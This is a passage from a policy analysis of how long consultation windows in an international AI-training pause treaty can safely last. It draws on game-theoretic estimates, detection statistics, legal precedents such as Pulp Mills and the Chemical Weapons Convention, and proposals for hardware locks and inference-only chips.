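| Leader that needs 12 months' worth of progress to win | 7.0 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

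The last row matters because a treaty would normally give both sides the same window. If the leader is the one that might cheat, 2 months are left after a year instead of 3.6.

The limit applies only while the rival could catch up before the pause ends. If the pause is due to end in four months and the rival needs six, the leader will restart before the rival catches up anyway.

A three-month detection delay is a demanding assumption. In Gan's game, inspectors find a secret programme at a random moment. The lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating at the start of the pause takes about 31 months on average to find one, and would find about 9% of secret programmes within three months. To find 90% of them in that time, the governments would need about 24 times as much monitoring.

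A notice window that allows a timely response may still be too long to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring stays affordable only if at least 6.89 months of catch-up time remain after subtracting the time from a finding to the end of the restart. If the restart takes two months, this leaves 3.1 months for notice and consultation at the start of the pause, 1.4 months after six months and none after month 10.9. A drafter who wants to deter cheating as well as respond to it in time should use these lower figures, although they rest on invented payoffs.

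The safety margin depends on how the errors combine. Suppose the estimate of catch-up time could be wrong by two months, the detection delay by one and a half, and the implementation delay by one. Adding the three worst cases gives a margin of 4.5 months, which leaves 2.5 months at the start of the pause and nothing after a year. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all go the wrong way together. The usual rule, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a margin of 2.7 months, which leaves 4.3 months at the start and 0.9 months after a year.

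*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on experience of nuclear arms control to warn against worst-case thinking in verification. The warning also applies to notice windows, since a government that assumes the worst about every delay will conclude that it can never safely consult. But the government's errors in estimating detection time and its rival's compute may not be independent, because a rival that is good at hiding chips would delay detection and also have more compute than the government had counted.

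### A run already under way

The catch-up limit is about a rival overtaking the leader. A halt is also meant to stop particular models from being finished, so the accused developer's progress sets another limit:

notice window < time left in the run − implementation delay − safety margin

The detection delay does not need to be subtracted because it is already over when the notice goes out. State B's developer has 58 days of training left. If State A's response takes two months to have any effect, it will come too late even without consultation. If the response works within two weeks, perhaps because a foreign cloud provider cuts off rented chips, 44 days remain. Allowing two more weeks in case the estimate of the developer's progress is wrong leaves 30 days.

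Earlier detection would help more than shorter talks. State B's run is 87 days old when State A gives notice. If State A had found it on day 30, the developer would have had 115 days left, enough for more than seven weeks of consultation even with a two-month implementation delay.

A notice window should fit within the shorter of two limits, the time left in the training run and the time a rival would need to catch up. Early in a pause, the shorter limit will usually be the time left in the run, which is weeks, while catch-up times allow months. A drafter who considered only the rival's lag would choose a window much too long for a large run already in progress.

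### How long it takes to check an accusation

The lower limit is the time governments need to find out whether an accusation is true. A single alarm is weak evidence when breaches are rare. Suppose that 5% of the cases inspectors examine are real breaches, that their check detects 90% of those, and that it also raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Stage | Real breaches | Innocent cases | Chance that a case is a breach |
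|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one alarm | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| After a second alarm from an independent check | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

If the second check finds nothing, the chance of a breach falls to about 9%. These chances depend a good deal on the share of cases that are real breaches. If that share were only 1%, one alarm would make a breach 15% likely and two would make it 77% likely.

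Whether 49% is enough to act on depends on what State A plans to do. Gan's model does not include false accusations, but its payoffs can show how sure a government should be of a breach before it restarts training. Restarting leads to a race, which is worth 1.0 to the government. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if it is not. On these values, restarting is better only if a breach is at least 79% likely, so State A should wait after one alarm and restart after two. Requesting extra inspections does much less harm if the accusation is false, so one alarm could justify it.

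The second check must have different weaknesses from the first. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's electricity supply. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In any five-minute period, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

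Some ordinary work, such as running a finished model on a large batch of stored requests, has a similar rhythm and could set off the same meter day after day. If half the innocent sites that triggered the first alarm also triggered the second, two alarms would make a breach only 63% likely. Checking the developer's records or repeating a sample of the declared work would provide more evidence than another week of meter readings.

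Collecting sensor readings takes up little of the notice window. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. A sensor on the chip's own power supply can be faster. In tests described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), it raised the alarm a median of three seconds after hidden training began. Both methods need equipment installed before the dispute, and neither would help with a site that inspectors do not know about.

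Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if inspectors monitor many sites. Daily tests at 1,000 sites, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would produce about one false alarm a day. If there were one real breach a year, more than 99% of alarms would be false. The 5% false-alarm rate in the example therefore suits a site that is already under suspicion.

The work people have to do after the alarm takes up most of the time. One plausible timetable would give State B three days to reply, inspectors one day to reach the site, a week to compare records and repeat part of the work, and both governments three days to discuss the result. That makes 14 days, if State B cooperates and the treaty has already settled the terms of access. In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues envisage a dispute process lasting hours or days, so that, they hope, states will wait for a ruling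 before they act. Inspectors probably could not examine months of records that quickly. In Iraq in 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector still wanted months more when the invasion began.

### Why more time may not settle the question

Extra days of notice help only if inspectors can see what they need. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. Inspectors who see enough to confirm what a cluster is doing may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves the other side in doubt, so it asks to see more. Better AI analysis does not necessarily break this cycle, because tools that find a hidden run can also extract more secrets from the data.

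Daley argues that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable, within a range set by the technical evidence. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they did not choose either number. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

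A similar argument could keep an AI consultation going indefinitely. The accused government could always propose one more test, and officials in the accusing state who wanted to leave the treaty could reject any result short of certainty. Daley recommends that the parties test their monitoring methods together before they take negotiating positions, and measure how quickly each method works and what it reveals. The results would also give drafters a better basis for setting the lower limit than the 14-day assumption above. The treaty could then specify which checks the inspectors will make and end the consultation when those checks are complete.

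### Finke's four months

Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months, the record construction time for a frontier data centre. He assumes that an outsider has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit but still has to build a data centre to use them. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A developer accused of a breach already has a working cluster, so construction times are a poor guide to how long it needs to finish a run. In four months, State B's developer could complete about 84% of a full run, and it has only 40% left. A four-month window would fit within the catch-up limit at the start of Gan's main example, when the limit is seven months before subtracting any margin, but not a year later, when it is 3.6 months.

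Finke's reasoning also gives no minimum length for the notice window. A withdrawing state must describe the extraordinary events behind its decision but need not show that another party broke the treaty. His four months is the longest wait a departing state could tolerate, and he does not estimate how long checking a claim would take.

Even for withdrawal, the figure leaves out two delays that work in opposite directions. If the members took a month to notice the building work, the outsider would finish its data centre a month before they were free to train. But the outsider would still have to do the training run, which could take several more months.

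### Fixed, graded and shrinking windows

A treaty could use the same notice window in every case, shorten the window for serious breaches, or shorten it as the pause goes on. Each rule depends on different information, and the parties could abuse each one in different ways.

| Rule | What the parties must measure | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The date of notice | The developer cheats late in the pause, when the same window gives it a bigger advantage |
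| Graded by severity | The size of the suspected run or cluster | The developer splits up the run, or the accusing state exaggerates it |
| Shortened on a schedule | The date of notice and the date the pause began | A government bargains for a schedule that suits its own plans |
| Shortened with measured compute | Each state's chips and their speed | A state hides chips to keep its window long |

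A fixed window is easy to apply, but it has to be safe on the worst day of the pause. In Gan's main example, with five months of other delays and no safety margin, the longest safe window is about 22 days at month 24 and zero by about month 28. No fixed window would therefore work throughout a three-year pause. A short one might still suit a one-year treaty, because the parties would have nothing to measure and so little to argue about.

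Cluster size is a better basis than severity for grading the length of a notice window, because it indicates how fast a breach can get worse. Grading by severity would allow more time for small breaches, such as a run slightly over the limit, but a small breach can grow during the talks. State B's cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP after seven hours, 10²⁵ after three days and 10²⁶ after 29 days. If the treaty allowed 30 days for a run that had just crossed the lowest limit, the run would be a hundred times larger before the talks ended.

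A developer could respond by splitting the work among several clusters that each fall into a milder grade. Daley lists the treatment of distributed runs among the questions negotiators would have to settle. The accusing state, meanwhile, would be tempted to describe every breach as serious to get the shorter window. An inventory of registered chips would limit both tactics, but only at sites on the register.

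A graduated response is easier to defend. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. A treaty might permit closer inspection immediately after one alarm, trade measures after State B has had a few days to reply, and a restart of training only after a second check. The measures that would do the most harm if the accusation were false would then need the most evidence. State B would also have less reason to delay, because some consequences would begin during the consultation.

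The notice window could follow a schedule, starting long and shrinking as chips accumulate. Once the treaty is in force, applying the schedule would require measuring only elapsed time. With 2.7 months allowed for errors, Gan's main example would permit a window of 4.3 months at the start, 0.9 months after a year, and none from about month 16. The window would shrink by roughly eight days for each month of the pause.

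The weakness of a schedule is that it depends on a forecast of compute growth. If chips doubled every three months instead of every six, catch-up time would fall to 6.89 months by month 10.9, eight months sooner than expected. The original schedule would then allow a notice window of 3.9 months, before any margin, when only 1.9 months would be safe.

A window tied to measured compute would adjust to faster growth. Under Gan's simple catch-up formula, a follower that doubled its chips at the start of the pause would catch up in about 10 months instead of 12, so the treaty would shorten its window by two months. A state that stockpiled chips would get less notice before a response, which might slightly discourage stockpiling. The United States has far more chips than China, so it might get less notice, and American negotiators could reject that.

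The count of the follower's chips would have to be accurate. If the follower hid a fifth of its chips, its window would be about 20 days too long, and if it hid half, two months too long. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, and they leave open what response should follow detection. A chip count would also miss improvements in algorithms, so the parties would need to agree on a correction for them and update it regularly.

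A schedule looks like the best main rule, combined with a chip count that can shorten the window but never lengthen it. A state would then gain less by hiding chips, because nothing inspectors found could extend the window beyond its scheduled length. The parties would also know the longest possible delay when they signed.

### When checking takes longer than the treaty can allow

If a check takes 14 days and the safety margin is 2.7 months, the lower limit passes the upper one at about month 14 of Gan's main example. If the rival has equal compute, this happens on the first day. A window set between the two limits would then give the governments too little time to check the claim, and a response would still come too late.

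Shortening the other delays may leave enough time. Suppose inspectors could detect a secret programme in one month and the injured government could restart training in two weeks. Against a rival with equal compute, this would leave 2.9 months for notice and consultation at the start, 0.9 months after a year and nothing after two years, before setting aside any margin. Governments could prepare for a quick restart, but they might find it difficult to keep a training programme on standby while promising not to use it.

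The parties could slow the fall in the upper limit by restricting the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the treaty's governing council cap yearly production. A cap introduced late in the pause would be less useful because the parties would keep the chips they already had. Gan suggests that both sides resume development earlier, which would leave a cheat less time to exploit but would also shorten the pause.

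The parties could also make the check quicker. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors or monitoring equipment at every large cluster all the time, so nobody would have to negotiate access after an accusation. If the verification methods could not show that chips were complying, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Checking whether a chip is running is much faster than checking what it is computing. The shutdown rule would be costly for a company whose customers depend on those chips, and a state could abuse it by claiming that no evidence was ever good enough.

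If none of this closes the gap, the two governments might settle for a weaker agreement, such as Daley's, which would require them to declare large training runs but not ban them. Daley expects this to appeal to them only if neither believes a small lead would last. Governments that still want a halt would have to stop the disputed work while inspectors check it, or let the accusing state act before the inspectors finish.

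## Freezing activity during talks, and acting before them

A standstill duty would require the accused developer to stop the disputed work while the governments talk, which would make a long consultation less dangerous. Alternatively, a treaty could let the accusing state respond immediately and consult afterwards. States have tried both approaches in disputes over rivers, coastlines and air routes.

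### Building while the talks go on

The leading case on standstill duties concerns two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which runs between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning works that might seriously harm the other must submit them to a joint commission, which has 30 days to make a first assessment. The other country then has 180 days to study the plans. If it objects, the two have another 180 days to agree. Uruguay authorised one mill in 2003 and the other in early 2005, before completing this procedure for either.

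In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken the treaty. Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills while the procedure was under way, because the talks would otherwise have had no purpose. The treaty did not expressly ban building, but the Court inferred a ban from the treaty's aims and from an article that let work proceed if the other side did not object. A court might read a standstill duty into the consultation clause of a halt agreement in the same way, but State A could not count on it.

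The judgment gave Argentina little. In 2006 the Court had refused to stop construction while it heard the case. One mill began production in November 2007, and the company behind the other gave up its site. When the Court ruled in April 2010, it treated the ruling itself as a sufficient remedy for the breach of procedure. It found no unlawful pollution, so the mill stayed open. It also held that the duty not to build had ended with the negotiations in February 2006. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could wait for the talks to end and then resume training. A standstill in an AI treaty should therefore last until inspectors report, and the parties should agree in advance on a penalty for breaking it.

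The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 explicitly requires a state planning works that could seriously affect other states on a shared river to notify them and wait six months for their reply, or twelve if one of them needs longer. If one of them objects and asks for a pause, the planning state must hold off for another six months while they negotiate, so the total wait can reach 18 months.

Article 19 of the Convention lets a state build at once if the works are of "the utmost urgency" for public health, public safety or an equally important interest. The state must formally declare the urgency, share its data and consult if asked. This exception favours the state that wants to build, and in an AI halt, State B could use a similar one to argue that it urgently needs the new model to defend itself against cyberattacks. A standstill duty could exempt urgent services that run on existing models,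 but exempting training would defeat the duty's purpose.

Courts have also ordered partial standstills. In September 2003 Malaysia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend Singapore's land reclamation in the strait between them. The tribunal issued its *Land Reclamation* order 33 days later. It did not suspend the work, but it barred Singapore from reclaiming land in ways that might irreparably harm Malaysia's rights or seriously damage the marine environment. It also told the two countries to appoint independent experts, who had up to a year to report. Singapore had already promised to do nothing irreversible in one disputed area until the experts' study was complete. The countries settled in 2005, after the experts reported.

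Stopping only the irreversible work burdens the accused less than stopping everything. This suited a coastline where engineers could see which wall would be permanent, but in a data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish training from other work. An order that took 33 days would also come late, because State B's run would have gone from 60% to 83% complete by then.

### Watching the exits

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors can secure a site before they have permission to enter it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. The table gives the treaty's deadlines, counted from the notice to the host, assuming the inspectors arrive as early as the treaty allows.

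| Hours after notice | What happens | Who watches the exits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectorate tells the host which site it will visit | Nobody |
| 12 | The team lands, and the host may propose a wider boundary around the site | Nobody |
| 24 | The host must start recording vehicles that leave | The host |
| 48 | The host must have brought the team to the site | The inspectors |
| 120 | The host must let the team inside | The inspectors |
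| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | The inspectors, until they leave |

The host can spend up to three days arguing about the boundary and the terms of access after the inspectors reach the site. During that time the inspectors can photograph the exits and check departing vehicles, so the host has little chance to remove heavy equipment. In five days State B's developer could complete only about 3% of its full training run, so such a timetable would also do little to help it finish.

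The procedure protects data less well. For the first 24 hours nobody has to watch the exits, and for the next 24 the inspectors depend on the host's own records. They may not search people leaving the site, or their private cars. A developer could carry a checkpoint out on a few portable drives, or send it over a cable before the inspectors land. The host may also log off its computers and cover sensitive equipment, so an AI inspector would be able to examine very little. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested the timetable in a real dispute.

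Scher and colleagues based the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on this procedure, but cut the wait for access to 24 hours. During that time, officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. The draft also shortens the correspondence that may precede an inspection. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The notes to the draft suggest that even five days may be too long.

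The draft is weaker on who can order an inspection. Its governing council must approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A two-member council could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both members opposed it.

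### What a standstill would freeze

A forbidden training run is already illegal, but a separate duty to suspend it would give State A a violation that is easier to prove. To show that State B broke this standstill, State A would only need evidence that the chips kept running after notice, whereas showing that State B broke the halt requires evidence of what the chips were computing. The duty would also cover work that turns out to be legal, because its legality would still be unknown.

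For State B's developer, a standstill might start with an order to save a final checkpoint and stop the training run. Inspectors would seal the checkpoint by encrypting it with two keys, one held by each government, and the developer would delete its working copies. If the run passed the check, both governments would release their keys and the developer would resume where it had stopped. If not, they would destroy the file. Sealing makes the standstill easier for an innocent developer to accept, because the developer loses time but no work. But sealing can't show that the developer has no other copy.

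If the developer obeyed a freeze, a 60-day consultation would end with 58 days of training left instead of a finished model. The developer could still install more chips during the pause to finish faster afterwards, so the freeze has to cover new equipment as well as the training run. Freezing one site also doesn't stop chips from accumulating elsewhere. In Gan's main example, a 60-day wait shortens the rival's catch-up time by about half a month even if nobody trains.

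If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle would cost an innocent developer about $67 million over 14 days and $288 million over 60 days. The developer could avoid much of this cost if it could keep serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, and a treaty could apply the same rule to a single disputed cluster.

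An inference-only rule is harder to check than a complete shutdown, and it may not stop all forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a capable enough model could do restricted research while running as ordinary inference. Inspectors would then have to examine what the model was being used for. A complete shutdown is therefore safer for a two-week pause, but allowing inference becomes more attractive the longer the check takes.

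The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes two duties to stop. Developers would have to declare any run above 10²² FLOP, and a technical body could demand checkpoints and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. A government that discovered a run above the treaty's limits on its territory would have to halt and report it. An accusation from another country triggers neither duty, so a government that denied the run existed would not have to stop it. Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a run by one of its own developers. A standstill that began automatically with formal notice would apply despite a denial or a veto.

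Standstills would also give governments a new way to harass a rival. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each inspection triggered a 14-day standstill and State A aimed them all at the same cluster, that cluster would be idle for 280 days a year. A treaty could limit the number of standstills for each site, or require stronger evidence for the second than for the first.

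### Acting before consulting

The *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001), written by the UN's International Law Commission, allow an injured state to take urgent countermeasures before offering to negotiate, if they are necessary to preserve its rights. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 52, an injured state must normally call on the other state to stop the breach and make amends before it takes countermeasures. It must also announce its decision to take them and offer to negotiate. The exception for urgent countermeasures removes only the requirements to announce the decision and offer negotiations.

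The Commission's commentary justifies the exception by explaining that notice could defeat its own purpose, because a state that expects countermeasures could quickly withdraw its assets from banks in the injured state. The commentary suggests that temporarily freezing those assets might qualify as urgent. This reasoning carries over well to AI, since a state can move a model checkpoint out of a data centre as quickly as it can move money out of a bank.

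The exception does not remove the duty to call for an end to the breach, but State A could make that demand at the same moment it acted. It might freeze the developer's foreign bank accounts, or order companies on its territory to cut off the developer's access to rented chips. Such measures must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. State A would have to suspend them if the breach had stopped and the dispute was before a court that could bind both sides.

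The *Air Services* award of 1978 shows how a state can apply pressure and negotiate at the same time. Pan Am had begun moving passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on its route from the American west coast to Paris. France said its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow this, and on 3 May French police surrounded one of the planes in Paris and kept the passengers on board. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 31 May it ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles from 12 July. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the ban never took effect.

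The arbitrators sided with the United States in December, both on Pan Am's change of aircraft and on the threatened ban. They declined to set a rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially where the state using them also offers a faster way to settle the dispute. They thought the case for countermeasures would be weaker once a tribunal was in place and could order interim protection.

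The American order worked as a deadline because it gave France six weeks to agree. State A could not give State B's developer that long, because six weeks would use up 42 of its 58 remaining days. Money could also compensate Pan Am for its loss.

### When every breach is urgent

The obvious objection to an urgency exception is that State A could invoke it every time and never consult. Any large training run is urgent by the standards of a treaty that allows 60 days for talks. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention has the same weakness, because it leaves "special urgency" undefined.

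The wording of the exception makes some difference. Article 52 allows urgent measures that "are necessary", not measures the state considers necessary, so a court could decide whether a measure qualifies. Courts can sometimes review even the looser wording. A trade agreement lets WTO members take action they consider necessary for their essential security in an international emergency, but in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. The United States rejects that view, and there may be no court to decide an AI dispute, so careful wording will not be enough.

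A treaty could instead define urgency by facts that both sides can check. It might allow immediate action only against a cluster above a certain size, and only if the run would otherwise finish before the consultation ended. State B's run would pass that test because it has 58 days left, but a run with 120 days left would not. State A would still have to estimate the finish date, but the treaty would require it to publish the estimate, and inspectors could later compare it with the developer's records.

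An urgent measure based on a false accusation would do less harm if it expired automatically. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. Similarly, an urgent measure against State B could lapse after 14 days unless a second check supported the accusation. The 14-day count would have to pause whenever State B refused access, or State B could stall until the measure lapsed.

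Compensation would discourage careless accusations. Based on the figures in the previous section, a single alarm is wrong about half the time. If State A froze clusters like State B's for two weeks after every alarm and had to pay compensation when the alarm was false, it would owe an average of about $34 million per freeze. That might make officials wait for a second alarm in a doubtful case, but it wouldn't stop a government willing to pay that much to slow a rival.

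Review after the event is hardest to arrange when the acting state is powerful. The draft permits Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A state should normally try sanctions and similar steps first, but it may skip them in an emergency. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The governing council then reviews the action and can order penalties if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. However, the United States or China could block a finding against its own action.

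Protective Actions also go well beyond countermeasures, which exclude force. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence and extends that right to pre-emptive action. Many governments reject such a broad reading. The draft's parties would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified action, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise. An urgency exception is much easier to defend for measures that State A can undo if the accusation is false, such as cutting off rented chips, than for destroying a building.

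A domestic case shows that an early stop can be reversed, and suggests how that might work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the suspension earlier that year of an Anthropic model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained an additional safeguard. However, the case concerned the use of a finished model in one country, where the company and the government could settle the matter through courts and ordinary channels.

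### Leaving the treaty without the chips

State B could also use the draft's twelve-month notice period for withdrawal to prepare to race, so Scher and colleagues attach a condition they have not found in earlier treaties. During that year, the departing state must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable, under international supervision. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves.

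A state that cooperated by handing over its chips would be harmless by the time it left. But a state that wants to leave in order to train frontier models has no reason to hand them over and would probably refuse on the first day. Its refusal would be an early warning, perhaps eleven months before the exit took effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT despite the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, including chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working, and switches that let each country shut down the other's clusters.

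### Chips that a rival can switch off

Plan A builds its whole enforcement system on such options. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres are in Canada, and its chips need messages from the United States. If either government finds that the other has cheated, it withholds the messages and destroys the other's data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapses, he wants the data centres built under it destroyed, so that any race starts from roughly where things stood before the deal.

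The messages are more useful than the bombs during a notice window. If a chip needs a new message every day, State A can stop State B's cluster within a day by withholding the message. With weekly messages, the cluster could complete at most about 5% of its run after the last one. State A can also resume sending them if the accusation proves false. The implementation delay would shrink from months to days, leaving more time for talks.

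Forethought doubts that the system would work fast enough in a crisis. An intelligence explosion late in the plan might be over so quickly that taking a few days to detect it, deliberate or destroy hardware could be too slow. The cheating party might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. It might also copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, then rebuild with a head start.

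Forethought is most worried that a government would choose not to act. Suppose the United States cheats and China must decide whether to respond. If China carries out its threat, both countries lose their new data centres and fall back on older chips kept in storage. China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Responding would hurt China's economy and its position in the race, so it makes sense only if China fears an uncontrolled AI more than an American victory. An unsure government might talk itself out of responding during the consultation period.

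Forethought suggests that governments could automate this choice with highly reliable AI systems that destroy data centres when they detect a violation. This would eliminate the notice window and any chance to correct a mistake. Even accurate sensors would raise frequent false alarms across 1,000 sites. An automatic system might reasonably withhold messages for a day after one alarm, but it would need far better evidence to destroy anything.

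Kokotajlo expects the two sides to rely heavily on less formal talks. He compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such contact would probably clear up many misunderstandings before anyone made an accusation. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, while under this deal the likely cheat is the other government.

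### Locks that slow the response

Hardware controls can also hold back the state that obeyed the treaty. In Gan's model, the threat of a restart deters cheating. But if State A's chips need messages from State B to run, State B can cheat and then refuse to send them. If State B had also secretly broken the lock on its own chips, State A's key to them would no longer work, and State B would keep training while State A's chips sat idle.

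Aarne and Petrie (2025) also warn, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that if one bloc designs the security processor that controls another bloc's chips, a deliberate flaw in the licensing system could let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways. One remedy is to fit each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. This blocks a secret back door in either processor, but either bloc might then stop the device by making its own processor give the wrong output.

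A treaty could have a neutral body hold an emergency key for each side, so that the lock doesn't block a legitimate response. If inspectors confirmed that State B had cheated, that body would unlock State A's chips. The key would be a tempting target for spies, and State B would dispute the finding, so unlocking the chips might take weeks, which would count towards the implementation delay.

### The hardwired pause

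In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed building the limit into the chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the plan, summarise it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, some with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would then phase out the older chips. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at a few internationally run sites.

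A hardwired pause addresses the main reason that notice windows shrink. Chip stocks could keep growing, but the new chips would be of little use for training, so adding them would not shorten the time a cheat needs to catch up. An accused developer could no longer speed up a training run by diverting chips from serving customers. As the old chips disappeared, a secret run would need more time to finish.

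The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm supplies the most advanced machines for printing them, and that firm depends on a single German supplier of mirrors. The plan also relies on the large scale of frontier training. In an interview with Nautilus, Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, close to the hypothetical run in State B. He argued that a project of that size is very hard to disguise.

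The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it has, a training run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1/59,000 of that computation in ten years, which a hundred H100s could supply in under three days. Efficiency would almost certainly improve more slowly if nobody could test new methods at scale, and a hundred chips may not have enough memory. Even so, the potential gains are large enough that a ban on chips would also need a limit on algorithm research.

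The plan would also slow a state's response to cheating. A government whose data centres held only chips limited to inference could not respond by restarting its own training. It would first have to make training-capable chips, which takes months even on a working production line, and its own lines would have been dismantled or converted. The delay may exceed the longest restart time allowed in Gan's main example, which is about five months, or about eight and a half if monitoring costs half as much. These figures assume that the cheat has plenty of chips. A cheat with only a small hidden stock would also be slow, so the plan is safest if the first count of existing chips misses very few.

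The article, which also appeared in Mint, acknowledges that the pause might not last without such a count. The scientific sites could also serve as a reserve for restarting, but their host country would be tempted to seize them. It may be better to stop relying on the threat of a restart and agree on other penalties, such as cutting off a violator's supply of new chips and access to approved models.

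### What governments could use now

Inspectors could freeze a known cluster today by cutting its power, sealing the racks and watching the doors, none of which requires new technology. Governments could also write standstill duties, expiry dates and compensation into a treaty now.

Remote monitoring is less advanced. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners evade it, so their draft starts with on-site inspectors. Fithian says the tools for verifying a pause are still in development. Kokotajlo's team is more optimistic, estimating that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. These estimates come from supporters of the plan, and nobody has yet installed such a system.

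Human auditors could replace some of the missing verification equipment. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology. Auditors already inside a company could check a disputed run within days, but they would not help with a cluster that the company or its government had kept secret.

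No remote lock exists that two rival governments would both trust. Many chips have security modules, but Aarne and Petrie expect these to be too weak, because manufacturers designed them to resist ordinary commercial threats and rushed them to market. They recommend an open design that experts from several countries could examine, and they think a basic version could be scaled up fairly quickly. Factories would also need continuous oversight. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

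Inference-only chips exist, but only for small models. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from Taalas, a company in Toronto, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 built into the silicon. Taalas claims the chip runs 74 times faster than an Nvidia H200, though nobody has published an independent test. The chip still accepts small add-on files that adjust the model's behaviour, so even permanent weights don't completely fix what a model can do. The largest models have at least 50 times as many parameters, which would presumably have to be spread over many chips.

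In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.
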